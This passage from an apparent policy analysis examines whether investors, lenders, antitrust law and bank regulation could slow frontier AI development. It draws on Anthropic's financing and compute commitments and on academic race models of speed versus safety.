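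Banks' refusals to lend don't always work. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, which uses explosives to reach coal. On average, the policies led to no meaningful change in lending or mining. The results fit the paper's hypothesis that banks announced the policies under pressure and to improve their green credentials. Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain industries. Few banks took part, and the borrowers they dropped replaced them completely.

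Promises not to fund an industry can also weaken over time. Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025) reports that commercial banks provided more than $385 billion to the coal industry in the three years before July 2025, and that the amount was rising again. The figure comes from campaign groups that want banks to stop lending to coal, but it is still a reason to doubt that voluntary refusals will last.

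### Is frontier AI like coal?

Banks' withdrawal from coal lending worked better than share sales because it stopped new money and involved most of the industry's main lenders. Coal companies also couldn't switch banks easily, since a new bank has to learn about a borrower before it will lend. Frontier AI has some of the same features.

| | Coal companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Need for outside money | High, since plants are expensive and pay back over decades | High for OpenAI, falling at Anthropic as revenue grows, low for Google |
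| Main suppliers of money | Banks with long relationships | A few technology companies and SoftBank, plus many funds |
| Extent of refusal | Banks behind 60% of the debt adopted policies | No large investor is known to have refused over safety |
| Difficulty of finding a replacement | High, especially for small companies | Low in a popular round, high for tens of billions from one investor |
| Cost to those who refuse | Coal averaged 8% of these banks' lending | Possibly a major customer and a very large gain |

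The obstacle in the last row is probably the biggest. A bank could stop financing coal and keep more than 90% of its lending, but Nvidia would be refusing to finance one of the main buyers of its chips. Coal was also an unpopular industry that many investors expected to shrink, whereas people compete to buy shares in leading AI developers.

The size of AI rounds, however, makes refusals more effective. Only a handful of investors can promise $30 billion, so a few of them refusing could have the same effect as dozens of banks refusing to fund coal. If only pension funds had refused, OpenAI's March round would have hardly been affected. If Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had refused, OpenAI might have been left with $12 billion, at least until it found other investors or accepted a lower price.

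### What AI investors have promised

In November 2023, about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital Ventures, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. Under the commitments, start-ups should set up internal oversight, forecast risks, test their products and be open about how they work. The firms promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage these practices and to consider them when choosing investments. They didn't promise to refuse funding to anyone, and nobody can enforce the commitments. General Catalyst later joined Anthropic's $13 billion round.

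Shareholders of listed technology companies have voted on AI several times, usually on whether a company should publish a report. In February 2024, a trade union federation asked Apple to publish its ethical guidelines for AI and won 37.5% of the vote. That December, a proposal about where Microsoft gets its training data won about 36%. Apple's shareholders rejected another proposal about AI data in February 2025. Such proposals are normally advisory in the United States, so even a majority would not have forced the companies to publish anything.

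None of those votes would have limited training or spending. They show that a sizeable minority of investors want more information about AI, which is a much weaker demand than asking a company to slow down. The public can't put proposals to OpenAI, because its shares aren't listed.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to understand and take responsibility for the AI their companies develop or use, and to disclose how they manage the risks. The fund uses these expectations in meetings and votes, but companies don't have to follow them. Its rules largely keep it out of unlisted companies, so it has few private funding rounds to refuse.

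The Norwegian fund has refused to own some companies, including makers of tobacco and certain weapons. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell some of the largest technology companies over their work for Israel. A fund that invests across the whole market becomes more dependent on these companies as their share prices rise, which makes excluding them more expensive.

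Other public funds have invested in AI developers. Singapore's GIC, Qatar's sovereign fund and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025.

### The dispute over Anthropic's first investors

People who worry about AI have disagreed over whether to refuse to fund AI companies since Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years funding research on AI risk, led that round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also funds AI safety, took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares the following year.

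Critics argue that these investors should have coordinated to keep another developer from getting started. Anthropic's first months might have been harder without them, and harder still if the wider community of safety researchers had refused to work there. An investment by a well-known safety donor may also look like an endorsement, and owning shares can make it awkward to criticise the company later. One critic accepts that, by refusing, the community would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost influence over their work.

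Tallinn replies that Anthropic's founders would have raised the same amount anyway, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part. He concedes that naming such investors may have helped the company recruit its first staff. His general policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, because he reasons that his donations grow with his wealth and matter most if AI advances quickly.

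He still considers the criticism fair if the question is what policy all similar investors should follow. Each investor can correctly believe that someone else would replace her, even if no one could replace the whole group. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for more personal reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in its favour.

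Records from early 2021 could settle part of the dispute. Written offers from other investors would show whether Anthropic could have raised its $124 million elsewhere, and their dates would show how long a refusal might have delayed it. Early employees could say whether who the investors were affected their decision to join. Without such records and accounts, the best evidence is what similar companies raised before ChatGPT made AI fashionable in late 2022. Cohere raised $40 million in 2021, and in 2022 Adept raised $65 million and Inflection raised $225 million.

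Those sums suggest that Tallinn is probably right about the money, although two of the three companies raised much less than Anthropic, and Adept and Inflection raised theirs a year later. He may be wrong about the timing, because a delay of a few months in 2021 could have changed who joined Anthropic and how soon it became a serious competitor to OpenAI.

The records couldn't show whether investing was a good decision, because that also depends on whether Anthropic has made the race faster or safer and on what the investors' donations achieved. Tallinn's main grant-making programme gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, but he says that shares he couldn't easily sell limited his giving. If the proceeds arrive only after the most dangerous systems exist, investing first and donating later fails to achieve its own purpose.

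### The power of the purse

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks investors to use refusal to fund as a way to get answers from developers. It calls on everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. The questions are who inside an organisation can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

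Large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign funds would put the questions to the laboratories they own and every company they own that uses frontier AI. They would publish the names of the companies that hadn't answered and vote accordingly. Later, funds, insurers and cloud companies would make independent supervision a condition of money, insurance and compute. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a laboratory to answer if funds wouldn't hold its shares and hospitals wouldn't buy its products.

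The appendix lists fifty older ways of saying no, including football referees and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. One is the power of the purse, the English parliament's right to refuse the king money, which the Bill of Rights confirmed in 1689. The appendix adds that the owners of capital have the same power "and rarely remember it".

The comparison with parliament leaves out the possibility that other funders will replace those who refuse. Parliament's refusal was powerful because the king couldn't legally raise new taxes without its consent. Even so, Charles I ruled without parliament for eleven years, partly by stretching old levies that didn't need its consent. An AI developer has far more alternative sources of money than Charles did, and no single group of investors has a legal monopoly on funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the examples in the appendix illustrate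 principles and don't show that a mechanism would work for AI.

The proposal also doesn't call for anyone to slow down. A laboratory could name the person responsible for each decision, admit that nobody had ever stopped a training run, and keep all its funding. The proposal could still support a later refusal to fund, because investors would have a public standard to apply instead of a vague worry about safety. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

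One of their ideas for laboratories would suit investors better. They suggest that limits on training should take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, so that nobody loses by going first. Investors could likewise sign a pledge to refuse a round, which would take effect only once investors with enough money had signed. In the hypothetical $20 billion round, the pledge might take effect when signatories held $50 billion of the $60 billion. Until then, signatories could still invest, so nobody would give up a profitable investment for nothing. But competition law may prohibit such a pledge because it is an agreement among competing investors.

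### When a joint refusal might break competition law

In the United States, an investor acting alone can generally refuse to fund a company for any reason. Investors who agree with each other to refuse may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawyers call this kind of joint refusal a group boycott. Courts are harshest when powerful companies cut off a competitor from something it needs to compete. In other cases, they usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

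An agreement among Google, Microsoft and Amazon not to fund OpenAI would be especially risky legally, since all three sell AI products that compete with OpenAI's. Pension funds would have a better defence because they don't compete with OpenAI. But they compete with one another to invest in it, and if they agreed on a maximum price for its shares, a court might treat them as a cartel of buyers.

A concern for safety might not protect investors from antitrust law if they agree not to fund a laboratory. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. It could also reject investors' argument that an AI race was too dangerous. The constitution does protect some political boycotts,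 such as the one that Black residents of a Mississippi county organised against white merchants in the 1960s. In 1990, however, the court denied that protection to lawyers who had refused to take cases until their own pay rose. Investors who owned shares in a rival laboratory would look more like the lawyers, because they too could gain financially from their boycott.

A current case shows how courts might treat large investors. In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, claiming they had colluded against the coal industry by joining climate groups (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* [environmental, social and governance investing], 2026). In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the case to go ahead, including the claim that the firms had collectively used their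 shares to reduce competition (Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit (2)*, 2025).

At that stage, the states only had to show that their claims were plausible. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists the conduct the states relied on. The firms had joined the same climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, met managers of the coal companies and voted alike on disclosure. Many responsible investment campaigns use all of these methods.

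Vanguard settled in February 2026. According to ESG Dive, it paid $29.5 million, admitted no wrongdoing, and promised to keep its US businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment aims. It also agreed not to use divestment, or the threat of it, to change how companies behave. BlackRock and State Street were still contesting the claims in April, according to the case record at Law360. No court has yet decided whether the firms broke the law.

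The coal case concerns pressure on companies the investors already owned, not a refusal to fund new ones. It may still be relevant to AI, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the three investors jointly pressed both developers to train fewer models, a state could claim that common owners had restricted the output of competing companies, much as Texas claims about coal.

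Investors can reduce the legal risk by deciding separately. A fund can publish its own safety conditions and apply them to every developer, leaving other funds to decide for themselves. Privately promising to refuse together, or discussing what each fund will bid, is much riskier legally. But separate decisions are slower and less certain, and no fund can be sure that the others will also refuse.

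The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the president has sponsored for national defence. Congress could offer investors a similar defence for refusing to fund a developer after independent evaluators had found its safeguards inadequate. Funds could then sign a pledge that took effect only once the signatories held enough capital, without risking a lawsuit for having talked to each other.

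## Debt, suppliers' money and cash in hand

If investors refused to buy new shares in a developer, or a law banned such sales, the developer could still spend its savings and revenue. Other companies could also borrow to build what it needs. Anthropic's stock market filings contain enough detail to estimate how long it could keep growing this way.

### How long Anthropic could last

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and access to a $14.8 billion credit line, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. Thezvi points out that in June it still had most of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

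Anthropic has kept so much cash because customers pay most of its bills. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Compute and infrastructure cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter (UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*) and $9.9 billion in the third. The rise was partly due to $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*). Even at the third-quarter rate, its savings alone would have covered more than three years of compute. With customers also paying, a ban on new equity might never have forced Anthropic to cut anything.

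Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on far more compute than it now uses. Of this, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. From then through 2030, payments average $117 billion a year, about three times the third-quarter rate. Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* explains that Anthropic typically buys computing power 12 to 18 months in advance and records the expense only when the capacity becomes available. Its recent accounts therefore show very little of what it has ordered.

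The table shows estimates of when Anthropic would run out of money if it could sell no more shares after September 2026, with and without the $105 billion from its IPO and private placement. Its operations produced about $25 billion before compute costs in the first nine months of the year, roughly three-quarters of revenue. At October's sales rate of $81 billion a year, the same proportion would be $62 billion a year.

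| Yearly compute payments | Yearly cash from customers, after other costs | Money runs out without the IPO | Money runs out with the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39bn, the third-quarter rate | None | Early 2030 | Autumn 2032 |
| $39bn, the third-quarter rate | $62bn | Never | Never |
| As contracted | None | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |
| As contracted | $62bn | End of 2029 | After 2030 |

These dates are rough. The estimate spreads the payments evenly from October 2027 to the end of 2030, although they will probably start lower and rise as data centres open. It also leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips and more than $20 billion of AMD equipment, which Anthropic expects to buy under deals without fixed dollar commitments (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*).

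Anthropic could escape the ban with fairly modest growth. If its sales averaged about $98 billion a year until the end of 2030, a fifth more than October's rate, it could pay for everything it has ordered for that period without the IPO money. But sales could fall. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (2026). At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases.

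A ban would affect decisions before the money ran out, because managers who expected to run short of money in 2029 would probably stop ordering new capacity in 2027 or 2028. The ban would therefore first reduce the compute available several years from now.

### Borrowing through other companies

Anthropic's own bonds have a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade. Other companies can borrow much more cheaply against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, especially if a richer company guarantees the loan.

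Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo, a large private investment firm, agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for this one transaction. The company buys AI chips designed by Google and the equipment that houses them, then leases everything to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can have the hardware sold if the rent stops. They release the money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, so their lending never gets far ahead of what they could sell.

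Broadcom, which helps to design the chips, promises to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such support, is repaid last and pays 8.5% interest, while $24 billion of the supported debt pays 5.75%. Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to the lenders, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion, because part of the difference compensates for being repaid last.

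Buildings can be financed in the same way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct data centres for Anthropic, and Google promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack, which leases them, stopped paying. Google also backs a $15 billion package for a site in Texas, according to Forkast. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment. The four packages total about $128 billion, roughly twenty times the $6.2 billion that Anthropic owed on its own books.

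Anthropic sells no shares in these deals, so limiting share sales wouldn't restrict them. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, since Anthropic could arrange much of this funding when its revenue was far smaller. But Broadcom supported 87% of the first equipment loan, so most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom as well as Anthropic. That makes the deals weaker evidence that a developer could borrow such sums alone. Limiting suppliers' guarantees might slow this borrowing more than limiting share sales would.

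The October deal shows how the risk is divided. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding debt:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of outstanding debt − sale price of the equipment

If $60 billion were outstanding and the sale price were $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The sale price is hard to predict. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*).

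### Suppliers that finance their own sales

Suppliers can also put money directly into a developer. Anthropic can pay some of its equipment rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. Google could provide another $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that one Amazon credit line becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

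AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic agreed to take more than $20 billion of AMD computing capacity. Protos' *Inside AMD and Anthropic's 'chips for shares' deal* compares this to a rebate. A ban on new equity would stop AMD from buying the shares, but AMD could give Anthropic a discount instead. The discount would probably be less than $5 billion, because AMD would get no shares in return.

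Protos also links the deal to a Wall Street Journal report that the big cloud companies were capping Anthropic's compute. If so, Anthropic responded to its usual suppliers' limits by finding another supplier that would also invest. A limit on supplier financing would have to cover every major chip maker and cloud company, and count discounts and guarantees as well as cash.

### Cloud companies and state-backed funds

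Amazon, Google and Microsoft can build data centres with their own money and rent them to developers, so they don't need to lend developers anything. Their 2025 accounts, and Meta's, show how much building they could afford without borrowing.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Cash from operations in 2025 | Spending as a share of that cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $140bn | 92% |
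| Alphabet | $91bn | $165bn | 55% |
| Microsoft | $83bn | $161bn | 52% |
| Meta | $72bn | $116bn | 62% |

The figures for Microsoft leave out much of the equipment it leases. Even so, all four companies could have paid for the year's spending with cash from their own businesses, although Amazon had little left over.

Their plans for 2026 totalled about $725 billion after the first-quarter results, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The four companies' 2025 cash from operations would cover about 80% of the $725 billion. That cash flow has probably grown, so the true share should be higher, but dividends and share buybacks come out of the same cash.

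A rule that applied only to independent developers would not restrict this spending. Anthropic would become more dependent on the three cloud companies that rent it computing capacity, two of which also own large stakes in it, and all three would keep using part of their capacity for their own AI. Lenders have more influence over the cloud companies than they used to. In 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company that raised about $27 billion, mostly as debt, for a data centre in Louisiana.

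A ban would stop state-backed funds from buying stakes in AI companies in funding rounds, but they could still own data centres and rent them out. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and MGX of Abu Dhabi was among the other leading investors. MGX is already expected to share the costs of Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure plan, with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A government that wants AI infrastructure at home may also accept a lower return than a private lender would.

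### Why signed contracts make slowing expensive

An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of commitments, according to CNA's report. About 80% of these were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing capacity than it promised, it owes Google the difference, so stopping a training run on such capacity saves almost no money.

The Broadcom notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would add $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving about $1.18 of shares for each dollar owed. A safety delay that reduced sales could therefore also raise Anthropic's financing costs.

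Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but it can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Cancelling would save about $37 billion a year. However, SpaceX trains its own Grok models in the same group of data centres, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). It could use the returned chips to train Grok, so Anthropic's restraint might speed up SpaceX's AI development.

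The contracts make idle chips expensive, but they don't oblige Anthropic to use the chips to develop better models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had. As long as that demand lasted, Anthropic could slow its research more cheaply by moving chips from research to paying customers than by leaving them idle.

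If demand did fall, the developers' suppliers would suffer too. OpenAI has a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025). Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the capacity, and so has CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and had signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI by September 2025. If OpenAI couldn't pay, both companies would lose income they need to repay lenders. Nvidia would lose chip orders, and its shares in OpenAI would fall in value.

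Share prices already react to problems much smaller than a slowdown. Oracle's shares fell 5% after reports that its data centres for OpenAI were late, and another data centre company's shares fell more than 40% when it disclosed that a tenant had withdrawn, according to headlines listed with The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Suppliers with this much at stake have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown, or to lend a struggling developer more money so that it keeps paying them.

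Suppliers' financial trouble can also spread to developers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that some of its partners depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If they lost that financing, it said, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Tighter credit could therefore slow Anthropic even while it had more than $200 billion in the bank, which limits on share sales can't do.

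### Could bank rules slow AI?

Financial authorities have started to watch this borrowing. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half to come from outside the companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt, and warned that a fall in AI share prices could lead to losses on those loans. The same month, it began an exercise to test how private equity and private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks) would cope with a severe shock. Final results are due in early 2027.

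The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in October 2025 that banks in the United States and Europe had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to private credit funds and other non-bank financial companies. In January 2026, it estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November 2025 that share prices were stretched and that investment funds short of cash could make a fall worse.

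The IMF, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank do not appear to have restricted loans to data centres. The IMF can only advise governments, and the other two supervise banks in Britain and the euro area, while American banks and funds provide much of the money. An effective restriction would probably require action by the Federal Reserve and other US regulators.

They could start with capital charges. Basel III sets how much of each loan a bank must fund with its shareholders' money:

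capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

A company without a credit rating usually has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank that lends it $10 billion needs $800 million of capital for the loan. Some project loans already have a weight of 130% during construction. If regulators raised the weight for data centres to 300%, the bank would need $2.4 billion. If shareholders' money costs the bank 10 percentage points more a year than borrowed money, the extra $1.6 billion of capital would add $160 million a year to its costs, and it would have to raise the loan's interest rate by about 1.6 percentage points to recover that.

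That would be a very large increase in the capital charge, but it would raise interest by less than the 2.75-point gap between the supported and unsupported loans in Anthropic's first equipment deal, and lenders still found buyers for the unsupported part. A higher charge alone would probably raise developers' costs without stopping them, and would push more of the lending to private credit funds, which don't have to meet bank capital rules.

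Exposure limits are stricter because a bank can't pay to exceed them. Under the international standard, a bank may not normally lend more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. A bank with $200 billion in core capital could therefore lend up to $50 billion. If four such banks shared the $63 billion equipment deal equally, each would lend less than $16 billion. For the limit to restrict deals like this, regulators would have to lower it or count together all the loans that depend on the same developer's rent, whichever company borrowed the money.

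Private credit is harder to control, but private credit funds often borrow from banks and raise money from insurers. Regulators could limit bank lending to funds with large data centre holdings, or limit how much data centre debt insurers may hold. This would take longer than changing a bank rule, because different authorities supervise insurers, banks and funds.

Requiring disclosure would be the easiest measure to introduce. Under US accounting rules, a lease normally appears as a debt only once it begins, so most of a developer's future rent stays off its balance sheet. Anthropic reported $321.4 billion of future lease payments in June only because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a private developer could keep such figures secret. A duty to report large investments and the compute commitments behind them could also cover who guarantees those commitments and which payments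 the developer can cancel. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If regulators published the reports, lenders could see how much of that risk Broadcom and Google had taken on.

All these tools exist to protect the financial system, so central banks would struggle to justify using them for AI safety. A central bank can restrict a loan because the borrower may not repay it. By that standard, a developer whose dangerous model sells well is a good borrower, while one that delays its products out of caution may look risky.

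Supervisors also tend to loosen credit when a boom ends. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the Bank of England cut an extra capital requirement from 1% to zero so that banks would keep lending. If AI companies ran into trouble and threatened the wider economy, supervisors would probably do something similar, and the companies could start borrowing again before anyone had made their models safer.

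## Effects on competition and innovation

Any limit on funding would hurt some AI companies more than others. It could slow the industry as a whole and still leave a careful developer further behind a reckless one. It could also stop start-ups that were never dangerous.

### Who loses and who gains

The table compares three controls: a cap on how much each developer can raise, a general rise in the cost of capital, and a safety condition on new funding.

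| | Cap on round size | Higher cost of capital | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories | Lose most if they need more than the cap | Sell more shares or build less | Wait for money, but gain on rivals if they pass first |
| Large technology companies | Gain, since they can spend their own cash | Lose less than companies that need investors | Gain, unless the condition covers internal budgets |
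| New entrants | Gain investors at first, then reach the cap themselves | Lose most | Pay for tests they can barely afford |
| AI application firms | Gain investors, but may pay more for models | Lose investors | Wait longer for new models |
| Foreign rivals | Gain customers, but have weaker US models to copy | Gain if their own funding stays cheap | Gain, unless their governments copy the condition |

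A cap leaves investors with money they can't put into the capped company. A $50 billion limit would have cut $15 billion from Anthropic's May round, enough to fund thirty rounds of $500 million elsewhere. Some of that money would have gone to application firms, which build products on other companies' models, but some might have gone to new frontier developers. A cap on each company could therefore create more rivals and narrow the gaps between them.

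A cap on annual fundraising would also protect companies that raised money before it took effect. A newcomer limited to $50 billion a year would need almost two and a half years to raise as much as OpenAI did in its March round.

A higher cost of capital most hurts companies whose profits are far in the future. If investors start to require 25% a year instead of 20%, a payoff due in two years loses 8% of its present value, while one due in ten years loses 34%. An application firm with paying customers can survive this increase more easily than a laboratory that plans to spend years on a new kind of model.

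If funding rounds carry a safety condition, the cost of testing matters most to small companies. A $20 million evaluation would use up a fifth of a $100 million round but less than a thousandth of a $30 billion one. Regulators could exempt small developers, which are less likely to have dangerous models.

Application firms have another reason to worry about all three controls. A laboratory that is short of money may raise the price of its models or start selling its own versions of its customers' products.

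### What more rivals do to caution

Race models are mathematical games in which developers choose between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

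The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. Their enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, and it values that more if its enmity is high. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous. These two effects balance when

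safety = µ / (enmity × number of teams)

up to a maximum of 1. If µ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Adding teams can make the race safer when µ is large, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

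Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. A funding shortage might cause mergers by forcing weak laboratories to sell themselves. Shared ownership might also reduce enmity. Google, for example, is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so it would lose less from Anthropic's success than from OpenAI's.

When all capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows:

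leader's safety = lead over the second team / enmity

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. If a funding limit reduces only the leader's capability by 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. If it reduces only the second team's capability by 0.3, and no third team is close, the risk falls to 10%. Slowing the followers is therefore safer than slowing the leader. A cap that affects only the biggest fundraiser would raise the risk if that company is also the leader.

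This result depends on the leader winning the whole prize and on both teams responding perfectly to each other. The model also doesn't represent time. Most people who want to slow AI development want more time to learn how to make it safe, but extra time has no value in the model. Slowing every developer by a year without changing their relative positions would not change the risk in the model, though it might change the risk a lot in reality.

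The effect of public information is a problem for proposals to make developers disclose their compute commitments, because rivals could read the disclosures too. But in a later model, Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very intense race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A regulator could avoid the question by keeping the reports confidential, but lenders would then learn nothing from them.

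### When more expensive compute makes developers safer

Financial restraint often makes compute more expensive for developers, for example by raising interest rates on equipment loans. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how developers respond to the price. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

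safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning equals its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Safety is the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding it. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better model safe.

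If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer responds to higher prices by halving its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% (safety odds of 9) to about 93% (odds of 12.7). If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 88% (odds of 7.6). Less money therefore lowers the risk when capable models are much harder to control, and raises it when developers could have made the same models safe by spending more.

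Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 experiments as an example of cheaper compute helping, because language models in them became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. Those experiments are weak evidence about AI agents that break out of test environments.

Prices can also change for only one developer. A cap on outside investment would act a little like a subsidy to Google, because Google could keep buying compute with its own cash. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, since the others can't compete and the winner can be careful without losing. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect by encouraging the favoured developer to race harder. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the winner gains nothing from building better AI or finishing sooner, which is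 hard to believe of a company that sells its AI.

If one developer turns compute into performance more efficiently, the best policy also depends on θ. When θ is high, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, although helping neither may be safest. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because a developer that falls far behind cuts corners to catch up. Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is probably more realistic. Both race models therefore support slowing the followers in the cases the researchers consider most likely or most dangerous, but low θ is an exception in the second model.

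Funding the most careful laboratory doesn't always improve safety. It does help when that laboratory thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals think, and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in beliefs is small, the rivals' reaction can outweigh the benefit. If the careful laboratory differs only in how bad it thinks a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise its less careful rival. The rival then has less reason to cut corners, while the careful laboratory stays fairly careful even when it is behind. This complicates the argument that people should invest in Anthropic because of its attitude to safety.

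These results come from solving the game by computer for many chosen values, not from mathematical proofs. The model also has a fixed set of developers, though bankruptcy and the arrival of new competitors are two of the main things a change in funding would affect.

### What a funding limit would discard

Most start-ups aren't competing for the single prize that race models describe, but a general shortage of money would affect them too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They compared quarters in which investors funded many new companies with quarters in which they funded fewer.

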